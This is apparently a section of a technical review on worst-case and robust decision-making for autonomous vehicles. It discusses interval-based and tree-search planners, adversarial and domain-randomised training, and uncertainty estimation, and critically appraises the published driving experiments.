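The planner takes the minimum over models only after it has simulated a whole sequence. To see why, suppose entering the roundabout leads to a second choice, between speeding up and braking. Speeding up gives a reward of 1 if the other car leaves and 0 if it carries on, and braking gives the reverse. Waiting at the line gives 0.6 in both cases.

Suppose the planner first finds the minimum payoff of each complete action sequence across the models, then picks the sequence with the highest minimum. After entering, one follow-up action is worth 1 if the other car leaves, and a different one is worth 1 if it carries on, but each has a worst case of 0. Entering therefore scores 0, and the ego vehicle waits. If the planner instead solved each model separately and took the smaller of the two best payoffs, entering would score 1 and seem better than waiting. That score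 is wrong because it combines the payoffs of two different follow-up actions, and the ego vehicle can take only one.

The careless score of 1 would be correct if the ego vehicle always learned the other car's route just before its second choice, and the score of 0 is correct if it learns nothing. Real driving is usually somewhere in between, because the other car may signal or start to turn. The tree planner is somewhat too cautious because it compares fixed sequences, ignoring what the ego vehicle will learn on the way. In practice, the vehicle plans again after each step and can use the new information then.

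Taking the minimum earlier, at every step, would bring back the rectangular adversary and allow a different family of search methods. Standard Monte Carlo tree search builds a future one step at a time, picking promising next states, which implicitly relies on the Bellman equation. Leurent and colleagues rejected this method because the robust Bellman equation does not hold for a list of fixed driver types.

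### Enclosing the traffic in intervals

A planner can list the routes a driver might take, but there are too many possible driving styles to list. Leurent and colleagues describe each driver by five continuous parameters, which control how strongly the driver accelerates, brakes and steers. Trying ten values for each parameter would give 100,000 models for a single driver.

Their second planner replaces the list with a box. For a given policy of the ego vehicle, it computes a lower and an upper bound on every vehicle's position, speed and heading at each moment, so that the box $\Box S_t$ contains every state that any permitted $\theta$ could produce at time $t$. It then scores the policy by the worst reward anywhere in the box:

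$$\hat v(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \min_{s \in \Box S_t} r(s, \pi(s)).$$

This score never exceeds the policy's true worst-case return. For any permitted $\theta$, the state at time $t$ lies in the box, so its reward is at least the smallest reward in the box. Summing over time preserves the inequality, and cutting the sum off at a horizon $H$ can only lower the score because no reward is negative. This holds for every permitted $\theta$, including the least favourable one.

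The bound is loose in two ways. Suppose a car starts at 10 m/s with an unknown constant acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s². After three seconds it has covered between 25.5 and 34.5 metres, and its speed is between 7 and 13 m/s. The box includes a car that has covered 34.5 metres and is travelling at 7 m/s, which is impossible because a car that gets that far must be travelling at 13 m/s. The score also combines different possible drivers at different times. If a fast driver would block the crossing point in the third second and a slow driver would block it in the fourth, the planner subtracts reward in both seconds, although no single driver blocks the point in both. More computing does not remove this error, but it does bring the tree planner for short lists as close as desired to the best worst case.

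Evaluating a policy takes roughly as much computation as simulating two trajectories, one for each bound, however many types of driver the box covers. The planner still has to search for a good policy. Leurent and colleagues suggest evolutionary methods, which try many variants and keep the best, because the score contains a minimum that makes it hard to differentiate.

Both planners predict how other drivers will react to the ego vehicle's own plan. Most driving systems first forecast where the other cars will go and then plan a path around the forecast, so they may wait for a gap that another driver would have opened for them. In the interval planner, every permitted driver model brakes for a vehicle ahead, so the box for the car behind shifts backwards if the plan is to pull out in front of it.

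### The roundabout tests

Leurent and colleagues tested the planners in highway-env, a simple open-source driving simulator, with the ego vehicle approaching a busy roundabout. In separate experiments, they ran the tree planner with the other drivers' behaviour known but their exits unknown, and the interval planner with the exits known but the behaviour unknown. As before, the oracle planned with the true model and the nominal planner with one drawn at random from the set. Each result is based on 100 episodes.

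| Unknown | Planner | Worst return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 ± 0.16 |
| Routes | Nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 ± 3.53 |
| Routes | Robust (tree) | 8.99 | 10.78 ± 0.34 |
| Driver parameters | Nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 ± 2.38 |
| Driver parameters | Robust (intervals) | 7.88 | 10.73 ± 0.61 |

The robust planners had much better worst-case returns than the nominal planner. Their mean returns were also better, within about 1% of the oracle's. Worst-case planning normally lowers the mean return, but here the nominal planner probably failed often enough to pull its own mean down. If its bad episodes return about 2 and its good ones about 10.8, the means imply that roughly one episode in five went badly with unknown routes and one in ten with unknown parameters, which is consistent with the standard deviations. Leurent and colleagues report returns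 but not collisions, so it is unclear whether the interval planner's worst return of 7.88 came from slow driving or a late crash.

The comparison favours the robust planners in two ways. A randomly chosen model is a weak baseline, since an engineer would normally use the best available estimate. The simulator also drew the drivers' true parameters from the same uncertainty set that the robust planner used, so the true model was always inside it. The tests therefore show that the planners perform well in the worst case when the uncertainty set contains the true model, but they cannot show what happens when a driver falls outside it.

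### Learning about drivers on the way

A fixed set has to be wide enough for every driver, including the unusual ones. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, shrink the set while the ego vehicle drives. Their method needs a driver model that is linear in its unknown parameters. For a driver with speed $v$, at a distance $x_f - x$ behind a car with speed $v_f$, the acceleration is

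$$\dot v = \theta_1 (v_0 - v) + \theta_2 \min(v_f - v,\, 0) + \theta_3 \min(x_f - x - d_0 - vT,\, 0),$$

where $v_0$ is the speed limit, $d_0$ a standstill distance and $T$ a time gap. The three terms describe the driver's pull towards the speed limit, braking behind a slower car, and braking when the gap is too short. The formulas are known and only the weights are not. Two further weights describe steering.

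Before each decision, the method runs through four stages:

1. It estimates the weights by regression, looking for the values that best explain the accelerations observed so far.
2. It surrounds the estimate with a confidence ellipsoid, a region that contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. It converts the ellipsoid into bounds on where each vehicle can be, for any sequence of ego actions.
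4. It searches a tree of action sequences, giving each step the worst reward inside the bounds.

The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions where the data are informative. Suppose that $\theta_1$ is initially known only to lie between −1 and 1, that the noise in the measured acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and that the driver's speed differs from the speed limit by 1 m/s in each observation. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a standard setting for the regression, the formula places $\theta_1$ within about 0.094 of the estimate after 25 observations and within 0.049 after 100. But observations of a driver with no car ahead give no information about $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, because both braking terms are zero. The range for those weights stays as wide as it was, so the planner sensibly still allows for a driver who hardly brakes, which a planner that used only the best estimate would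 not do.

Computing the bounds in the third stage is difficult because a simple method can make them far too wide. Leurent and colleagues give the example of a quantity, such as a car's offset from the centre of its lane, that obeys $\dot x = -\theta x + \omega$, with $\theta$ between 1 and 2 and a disturbance $\omega$ of at most 0.05 in either direction. Every real trajectory settles within 0.05 of zero. But a simple interval predictor uses the upper bound to calculate how fast the lower bound falls, as though the car could be on both sides of the lane at once. Once the interval includes zero, its width grows more than sevenfold in every unit of time.

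Their improved predictor splits $-\theta x$ into a known part, $-1.5x$, and an error of at most $0.5x$ in size. It applies the known part to each bound separately, which pulls both towards zero, and widens the interval only for the error. In this example the width settles at 0.2, twice the true range of 0.1. A planner that used the simple predictor would soon find a possible collision in every plan and have no reason to prefer one over another.

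The method keeps a separate model for each possible route, because a driver who turns left follows a different lane centre from one who goes straight. It discards any model whose predictions are inconsistent with the latest observation. For the remaining routes, it takes the minimum at the end of each sequence, as the 2019 tree planner does.

### What the 2020 guarantee covers

The main safety result is a chain of inequalities. For any sequence of ego actions $\mathbf{a}$,

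$$\hat V(\mathbf{a}) \;\le\; V_{\text{rob}}(\mathbf{a}) \;\le\; V(\mathbf{a}),$$

where $\hat V$ is the planner's score, $V_{\text{rob}}$ the worst-case return over the confidence region and all permitted disturbances, and $V$ the expected return on the real system. The proof is the box argument again. It follows that if no state inside the predicted bounds involves a collision, the real system will not have one either.

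This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the driver model has the assumed linear form, the disturbances stay within known limits, and the ego vehicle observes the current positions and speeds exactly. The simulated cars do not exactly satisfy the linear assumption, because their steering involves sines and cosines. The planner replaces these with a linear approximation around the lane centre, so the theorem covers these cars only if the approximation error fits within the disturbance limits. The theorem does not guarantee that a collision-free sequence exists. In dense traffic every sequence may contain a possible collision, and the planner then picks the one with the highest score.

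A separate theorem bounds the return lost to caution. The loss has three parts: a constant for guarding against disturbances, an estimation error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations if the data remain informative about every parameter, and a planning error that shrinks with more computation. The theorem requires a reward that changes smoothly with the state. A collision makes the reward drop suddenly to zero, and Leurent and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

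### The intersection tests

In the driving experiment, the ego vehicle followed a fixed path through an intersection and chose at each step whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Leurent and colleagues compared the robust planner with two nominal planners that used the estimated weights as if they were exact. One nominal planner knew every car's true route, and the other picked the route that best fitted each car's movements so far. They also trained a DQN policy for 3,000 episodes. Each entry below comes from 100 random starts.

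| Planner | Collisions | Worst return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 ± 0.5 |
| Nominal, true routes known | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 ± 1.5 |
| Nominal, best-fitting route | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 ± 0.3 |
| Robust | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 ± 0.3 |
| DQN after training | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 ± 0.6 |

Most of the avoidable collisions came from committing to one guess about the other cars' routes. The planner that did this crashed in a third of its runs, probably because cars with different destinations drive almost alike until they begin to turn. The nominal planner with known routes crashed in 4% of its runs, and the robust planner, which did not know the routes, had no collisions. Its mean return was only about 3% lower than that of the nominal planner with known routes. In a simpler task, steering an object past obstacles with unknown friction, the robust planner's mean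 return was about 6% lower, and collisions fell from 4% to none.

Over 100 runs, the difference between collision rates of 33% and zero is beyond doubt, but the difference between 4% and zero could be chance. If two equally safe planners had four collisions between them, all four would fall on the same planner about one time in eight. A planner with no collisions in 100 runs could also have a true collision rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high for a real car.

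The DQN policy had about 1,058 collisions during training, in 35% of the episodes, which is more telling than its final 3%. The robust planner needed no such training because its designers had already supplied the form of the driver model, which DQN did not have. That is an advantage only if the form is right, and Leurent and colleagues warn that decisions based on a wrong structure could have dramatic consequences.

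The appendix sets $\delta$ to 0.9. By the paper's definition, the confidence region would then be guaranteed only a 10% chance of containing the true weights. Elsewhere the paper calls $\delta$ the confidence level, so the experiment probably used 90%. Even then, one confidence region in ten could exclude the true weights, and the clean record would be partly due to the looseness of the bounds.

The planner expanded 100 nodes per decision. With three actions, that is 300 predicted steps for each combination of routes. Four cars with three possible exits each have 81 combinations, which would raise the total to 24,300, so discarding impossible routes early saves a lot of computation. One hundred nodes are enough to try every sequence of four actions but not every sequence of five. At a depth of four, the theoretical bound on the planning loss is 6.6, when no return can exceed 10. The measured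 gap to the oracle was only 0.3, so selective search did far better here than the bound guarantees.

### Later combinations of intervals and trees

Vo, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Motion Planning With Minimax Objectives*, use nearly the same combination of intervals and tree search, and the same budget of 100 planning iterations, but estimate the unknown parameters differently. They assume that the combined noise and disturbance never exceeds a known limit. Each observation then rules out the parameter values that could explain it only with an error above that limit, so the set of remaining values can only shrink. However, a single error above the limit could permanently rule out the true value.

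In car simulations by Vo and colleagues, the planner had no failures on a motorway or at a T-junction. They compared it with two standard methods for mobile robots. The dynamic window approach failed in 9% of motorway runs and 7% of junction runs, and the timed elastic band failed in 6% and 4%. The planner took slightly longer than the dynamic window approach on the motorway. These results add little to the case for worst-case planning, because Vo and colleagues describe both rival methods as designed mainly for static obstacles. Some of the improvement must therefore come from predicting how other cars move. Testing a planner that used the same predictions but didn't plan for the worst case would have separated the two effects, as the nominal planners did in the 2020 experiment.

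Another way to prevent collisions is to forbid them outright instead of giving them a low reward. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2025), in *MDP-Based High-Level Decision-Making for Combining Safety and Optimality*, do this for overtaking on two-lane roads, including roads with oncoming traffic. Their decision-maker switches between following the lane, waiting and overtaking. Waiting costs most and following the lane costs nothing, so the car overtakes when it can and then returns to its lane. At every predicted step, the ego vehicle must stay outside an ellipse around each other vehicle:

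$$\left(\frac{x_e - x_j}{\Delta x_j}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y_e - y_j}{\Delta y_j}\right)^2 \ge 1,$$

where $(x_e, y_e)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ are the positions of the two vehicles, and $\Delta x_j$ and $\Delta y_j$ set the length and width of the forbidden zone.

The method guarantees *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planner can satisfy its constraints now, it can still do so at the next step. The interval planners lack this guarantee, which matters in overtaking because a car can be safe at one moment and have no safe option at the next. However, Wang and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the decision process. If an oncoming car travels at 25 m/s instead of the predicted 20, it comes 40 metres closer than planned over an eight-second manoeuvre. The planner can revise its decision at each step and abandon the manoeuvre, which helps if the error becomes visible early enough.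 A worst-case planner would account for the faster car from the start, but might then never overtake.

### Robust Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree by simulating many random futures, concentrating on the branches that have done well so far. Leurent and colleagues ruled it out for fixed driver types. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) makes the method robust by using rectangular uncertainty sets instead.

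The algorithm simulates futures with the nominal model and counts how often each next state follows each action. It then builds an uncertainty set around those frequencies, using total variation, chi-squared or Wasserstein distance, and updates the action's value with the worst distribution in the set. It combines the actions at a node with a weighted average that favours those with high values. An exploration bonus sends more simulations to actions the search has rarely tried.

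Unlike the 2019 tree planner, this method can handle random outcomes, such as a driver who yields 98% of the time. But it takes the minimum at every node, so its pessimism accumulates, as it does with rectangular sets.

Robustness adds a modest amount of computation. With $S$ possible next states, a robust update takes time proportional to at most $S \log S$, compared with $S$ for an ordinary one. With or without robustness, the error at the root of the tree shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of simulated futures, so halving it takes four times as many. Dam and colleagues could not determine how the error depends on the number of states and actions or the depth of the tree, and whether the method is fast enough for traffic depends on these quantities.

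They tested the algorithm on a betting game, on the timing of a financial option, and on Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross a slippery 16-square grid without falling into a hole. None of these tasks involves traffic. In Frozen Lake, the planners used a probability of slipping that differed from the true one. When the assumed probability was 0 and the true one was 0.5, ordinary search reached the goal in 34% of runs, and robust search with a Wasserstein set reached it in 45%.

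Other results from the same task suggest that robustness explains only part of robust search's advantage. At a true slipping probability of 0.3, ordinary search succeeded in 71% of runs when it wrongly assumed no slipping, but in only 10% when it assumed the correct value. The most likely cause of this drop is that 4,000 simulated futures were too few for the search to work well in a noisy model. With the correct model, there was no error to guard against, yet robust search still did much better than ordinary search, succeeding in 32% of runs with the Wasserstein set. Part of its advantage may therefore come from steadier value estimates.

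The size of the set would also need to change for driving. The main experiments used a radius of 0.5. With a total-variation set of that radius, the planner assigns at least a 50% chance of collision to every action that could lead to one.

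## Can a policy be trained to withstand a wrong simulator?

Worst-case planners run while the car is moving. The alternative is to train a policy beforehand in a simulator deliberately made hostile or varied. Choosing an action then requires only one pass through a neural network, which takes about 0.002 seconds on a small on-board computer.

### A driver and an adversary that learn together

Adversarial training approximates the max-min problem of a robust MDP with two neural networks. One network drives, and the other, the adversary, disturbs the driver's observations or the environment's response within a fixed limit. Training alternates between updating the adversary to worsen the current driver's performance and updating the driver to perform better against the current adversary.

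He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a method at Nanyang Technological University. Their driver receives 15 numbers: the distances and relative speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and the ego vehicle's own speed, acceleration and lane. It chooses among the usual five actions. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t + \beta J_\Delta\right], \qquad J_\Delta = -(1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{JS}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s+\Delta_o)\big) + \alpha \sum_a \Delta_d(a)\, Q(s,a),$$

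where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights.

The disturbance $\Delta_o$ shifts the 15 observed numbers by a limited amount. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much this shift changes the driver's action probabilities. The adversary tries to make the change large and the driver tries to keep it small.

The disturbance $\Delta_d$ consists of five weights, one for each action, that add up to 1. The adversary does the most harm by putting all the weight on the action with the lowest Q-value. In effect, the disturbance lowers the value of states in which a mistake would be very harmful. It doesn't change how the simulated cars move, although He and colleagues call it a disturbance of the dynamics. Suppose the best action has a Q-value of 10 in each of two states, while the worst has a Q-value of 8 in one and −40 in the other. With $\alpha\beta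 = 0.1$, the term adds 0.8 to the value of the first state and subtracts 4 from the second, so the driver learns to avoid the second.

Each round of training has four stages:

1. The driver acts in the simulator on undisturbed observations, and the program stores what happened.
2. The driver network changes its weights to raise the expected Q-value and to react less to $\Delta_o$.
3. Two value networks learn to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, including the adversary's term. The program uses the lower of their two estimates, to counter overestimation.
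4. Every few steps, the adversary changes its weights to lower $J_\Delta$.

The adversary therefore acts on the learning targets and never on the traffic, which follows IDM throughout.

### A mask for dangerous actions

He and colleagues added a safety mask, which sets the probability of certain actions to zero during both training and testing. It uses *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of rules from Intel for how much distance a car needs in order to stop behind another that brakes hard. Leaving out the short phase in which the brakes build up force, that distance is

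$$d_{\min} = \frac{v_r^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f},$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $b_r$ and $b_f$ their decelerations. If both travel at 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 169 metres behind one that can brake at 8 m/s².

The mask blocks acceleration when the car ahead is too close, braking when the car behind is too close, and a lane change when a car in the target lane is too close. If cars are too close both ahead and behind, the ego vehicle can neither accelerate nor brake. Unless a neighbouring lane is free, it has to hold its speed, even if the car ahead is stopping. The mask is a sensible filter for ordinary traffic, but it does not prove safety, and He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

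### Results against four other methods

He and colleagues trained each method for 400 episodes on a simulated motorway with normal traffic, using five random seeds. They then tested each one at other traffic densities and on a slip road that was absent from training. In half of the tests, a trained adversary disturbed the observations. Three of the four baselines are standard algorithms. D3QN is a refinement of DQN, while PPO and SAC train a policy network directly. The fourth, OARL, also trains against disturbed observations. The collision counts appear to be per ten episodes.

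| Method | Collisions, normal traffic (no attack / attack) | Collisions, dense traffic (no attack / attack) | Successful merges in dense traffic (no attack / attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 1.02 / 4.68 | 2.84 / 6.24 | 98% / 87% |
| PPO | 1.32 / 9.02 | 4.24 / 9.92 | 98% / 91% |
| SAC | 0.28 / 4.14 | 0.72 / 6.42 | 96% / 94% |
| OARL | 0.70 / 0.74 | 2.18 / 1.58 | 100% / 99% |
| He and colleagues | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% |

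The new method sacrificed little return for safety. In dense traffic without attacks, its return was 180, compared with 158 for OARL, and in light traffic the two were almost equal.

The comparison doesn't separate the adversary's contribution from the mask's, because He and colleagues did not test either part alone. OARL trains against disturbed observations but has no mask. Its collision count in normal traffic barely changed under attack, but it still crashed in about one episode in fourteen without any attack. Adversarial training therefore probably explains why the attacks had so little effect, and the mask probably explains most of the drop to zero collisions. A test of PPO with the same mask would have separated the two effects.

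### What a weak adversary hides

Solving the max-min problem requires finding the worst disturbance within the budget. A neural network adversary trained by small steps finds only a local optimum, a disturbance that no small change makes worse. If that disturbance causes a crash in 2% of merges, while another within the budget would cause a crash in 10%, the measured crash rate is 2%. The return against a learned adversary is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case return. A safety argument requires a lower bound, which the interval planners of Leurent and colleagues gave.

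The problem is worse when a policy is nearly certain of its actions. In a laboratory test, the policy of He and colleagues gave one action a probability that rounded to 100.00%, with or without an attack. In the motorway tests, attacks changed its action probabilities by a divergence of around $10^{-12}$. The policy may be extremely robust, but part of the result may come from an adversary that stopped learning, because an adversary that learns from how the probabilities respond gets almost no signal when they barely move. Attacking the finished policy with several freshly trained adversaries, or with a gradient-free search, would help distinguish robustness from a failure of the adversary to learn.

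Alternating updates can also cycle. The driver may learn to handle one disturbance, forget how while learning to handle the next, and then face the first again. He et al. appeal to convergence results for zero-sum games, but neural networks don't generally meet the conditions those results require.

### Imperfect perception without an adversary

Some methods aim for robustness to wrong observations without looking for the worst one. Xia, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision*, save electricity by running smaller perception models, and running them less often, in easy traffic. The decision network then receives less accurate positions and speeds. To keep it steady, they subtract a penalty from the learning target for the Q-value:

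$$y = r + \gamma\left[ Q(s', \pi(s')) - 0.4\,\big(\pi(s') - a'\big)^2 \right],$$

where $a'$ is the action that the car actually took in the next state during training and $\pi(s')$ is the one the policy would take now. The further the policy strays from what it has tried, the less credit it gets. This counters the tendency to overrate unfamiliar actions, but it puts no bound on how wrong the observations may be.

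In the CARLA driving simulator, a potential collision was less than four seconds away 2.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a predecessor that restrained only the policy network. Average speed was nearly the same. No method had a collision in the end-to-end tests, so the evidence concerns safety margins rather than crashes.

### Training in many simulators

*Domain randomisation* replaces the adversary with variety. The designer picks the simulator's uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as tyre grip or how readily drivers yield, and a distribution $\mu$ over their values. Training draws many simulators from $\mu$ and maximises the average return across them:

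$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_\xi}\left[G^\pi\right].$$

The method is popular in robotics because it needs no second network and the simulators can run in parallel.

Optimising a policy's average return across driver models protects it less than optimising its worst-case return. In the earlier merge example, which has five equally plausible driver models, merging is worth 7.4 on average and waiting is worth 5, so a policy trained on all five models merges, whereas a robust planner would wait. A policy that can recognise which driver it has met could do better than either, but only if the drivers behave differently before it has to commit.

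Averaging over simulators also can't correct an error that they all share. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this, shown here with illustrative numbers. In every simulator, one action leads to a costly state 55% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. In reality, the figures are 60% and 55%. The safety budget allows 55%, and the first action brings more reward. Training therefore picks the first action, which meets the budget in every simulator but exceeds it in reality. No choice of $\mu$ can help, because every simulator underestimates both probabilities by five percentage points.

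### Charging for disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps domain randomisation and adds pessimism. It treats safety as a separate constraint: the policy maximises reward, while the expected discounted sum of costs, such as collisions, must stay within a budget $d$. At each training step, $n$ simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The method adds their disagreement to the cost:

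$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\left(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\right),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of simulator $i$'s prediction and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism.

Suppose four simulators with different tyre grip predict the gap to the car ahead after one second of braking. On a dry straight they predict 9, 10, 10 and 11 metres, with a variance of 0.5. In a wet bend they predict 4, 8, 12 and 16 metres, with a variance of 20. The average gap is 10 metres in both cases, but the variance penalty for braking late is forty times larger in the bend, so the policy learns to enter the bend more slowly.

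The theory starts from a bound on the real expected cost, which is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions. If the penalty is at least as large as that term everywhere, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality.

The guarantee applies to average cost, so if a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the theorem permits roughly one collision in a hundred drives. It also assumes that some policy meets the tightened budget and that future cost changes smoothly with the state. The second assumption fits near misses poorly, because a small change in the state can decide whether the car crashes.

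The hardest condition is that the penalty is large enough, because nobody can check that without data from the real system. As and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the variance suffices with high probability if the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite when reality can produce an outcome that the simulators rule out. The guarantee therefore does not cover a driver who does something that no simulated driver does, however large $n$ is. In practice, the designer tunes $\lambda$. In the three simulated tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, eight per prediction were enough to keep within the budget and added little training time.

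### Traffic that learns

Random parameters and penalties leave the formula behind the simulated drivers unchanged, whereas *self-play* replaces it with copies of the policy being trained, so the traffic becomes more capable as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) used self-play on a very large scale in a system called GIGAFLOW. It also varied the reward weights, such as the collision penalty, so that the cars did not all drive alike. The weakness of self-play is that the policy trains among copies of itself rather than people. The self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues did worse among IDM cars than among its own copies.

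Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, make half of the cars deliberately awkward. These probing cars earn an extra reward for confusing the three cars nearest to them. To measure confusion, the program runs a car's network five times with different parts switched off at random, and looks at how much the estimated values and action probabilities differ. The reward is the change in this uncertainty since the previous moment,

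$$R_i = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of those three neighbours and $U_j$ the uncertainty of car $j$. Rewarding the level would teach a probing car to drive up to neighbours that were already confused. The other half of the cars simply try to reach their goals safely. As they get used to one kind of awkwardness, the probing cars have to find another.

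Training takes 1.5 billion steps, with no probing in the first 750 million. In tests, all the policy's cars drive normally. Marvi and colleagues trained the policy on traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 10,000 other Waymo scenes, where it controlled up to 32 cars. They also tested it on two datasets not used in training, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, where it drove one car and the others replayed their recorded paths without reacting.

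| Test set | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, with probing | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, with probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The score rose on all three sets, most of all on the unfamiliar maps, but collisions did not go down. On the Waymo scenes they rose by about a sixth, and judging by the spread over four training runs, that rise is at least as well supported as the small gain in score. The differences in collisions on the other two sets are well within the noise. Cars that replay a recording drive into anything in their way, which inflates the collision rates there for every method.

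The score also can't quite match its definition. Marvi and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which a car reaches its goal without a collision. A score of 99.12% would leave at most 0.88% for collisions, but the reported collision rate is 9.53%. The two figures must count different things, so the score is better read as a measure of reaching the goal. Probing traffic seems to make a policy better at reaching its goal in unfamiliar places, which is a kind of robustness, but this experiment provides no evidence that it prevents crashes.

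Marvi and colleagues also tested a small imitation of GIGAFLOW's varied rewards. It scored only 94.70% on the Waymo scenes, but it had the same short training as the other methods, so the result is weak evidence about the 2025 GIGAFLOW system.

### Outside the simulator

When a policy moves from the simulator to the real world, its sensor readings of position and speed contain errors that the simulator lacked, and the same action has different effects. A policy can cope with one of these changes and fail at the other, but published hardware tests mostly examine them one at a time.

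He and colleagues tested their simulator-trained policies against artificial perception errors on Hunter, a small low-speed vehicle. It drove across an empty laboratory space of 8 by 8 metres, and halfway across an adversary began to disturb the observations. Each run took 150 decisions at 30 per second, or five seconds, so the average speed cannot have been much above 1.6 m/s. All five D3QN policies, all five SAC policies, four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies turned off course once the disturbance began. None of the five policies trained with the new method did. Because the space was empty, the test measured steadiness under false observations, not collision avoidance.

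To test the effect of wrong dynamics, As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, then ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the robot. SPiDR, which is pessimistic about dynamics, stayed within its safety budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR also performed better on the car, where the domain-randomised policy drove too fast and often overshot its target. The robot completed every trial with SPiDR but fell in 88% of trials with RAMU, an earlier robust method run at its default settings. This is the clearest evidence that pessimism about dynamics carries over to a real machine. However, the experiments tested only errors in the machines' own dynamics and involved no other drivers. Disagreement between simulators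 of a robot's body is also probably more informative than disagreement between IDM cars with different settings.

Other vehicles do take part in the tests of Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their cars are one-tenth the size of real ones and tell each other by Wi-Fi where they are. The policies learned in CARLA with artificially delayed messages, and each had an extra value network that estimates the return when observations are wrong in the worst way. A safety shield then corrects the policy's commands. It uses a function $h$ that is positive while the situation is safe, such as the gap minus a minimum gap, and makes the smallest change to the command that ensures

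$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, a car with 10 metres to spare may close the gap at 5 m/s, and a car with 2 metres to spare at only 1 m/s.

On a miniature three-lane motorway with up to two obstacles, the full method had no collisions. Without the shield, it had one collision with no obstacles, two with one obstacle and three with two. Domain randomisation, which here means adding noise to the observations, not varying the physics, had two, three and five. Smith and colleagues report neither the cars' speed nor the number of runs behind each figure, so the counts can't be turned into rates. Each method also had the same collision counts on a second track, a two-lane oval, which is surprising for physical trials with different traffic.

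Their simulation results show more clearly how much each part of the method reduced collisions. Over 50 test episodes with messages two steps late, the full method had 2 collisions. A version that kept a shield but had not trained with delays had 15. Removing the shield raised the count to 42, and removing the robust training as well raised it to 45. Training for the delay clearly helped, but training for the worst observations made hardly any difference without the shield. The shield mattered most, as the mask probably did in the motorway tests of He and colleagues.

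## How does a lower confidence bound change which action is chosen?

A policy trained against disturbances still takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if little data supports the estimate. With a *lower confidence bound* (LCB), the program instead estimates how uncertain each Q-value is, subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest result. It can then choose an action with a lower but well-supported value over one whose high value may be a mistake.

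### Measuring the uncertainty of a Q-value

Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same Q-values separately. The networks give similar estimates in familiar situations because the training data constrain them all. In unfamiliar situations, their estimates differ more because they depend on chance differences in training. The standard deviation of the estimates measures this disagreement.

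The networks can end up too alike, though. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, warn that even a large ensemble may collapse to a few similar predictions. One remedy, *bootstrapping*, trains each network on a different random part of the stored experience. Another, the *randomised prior function*, pairs each trainable network with a second one whose random weights never change. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, use both, and combine the two outputs as

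$$Q_n(s,a) = \frac{O_n(s,a) + \rho F_n(s,a)}{1+\rho},$$

where $O_n$ is the trainable network, $F_n$ the fixed one and $\rho$ the weight of the fixed part. Take $\rho = 1$ and a familiar state with a true value of 6. If the fixed networks of two members put out 2 and 8, training moves the trainable ones to 10 and 4, and both members answer 6. In an unfamiliar state, nothing has taught the trainable networks to cancel the fixed ones. Outputs of −3 and 9 from the fixed networks and 8 and 5 from the trainable ones would give answers of 2.5 and 7.

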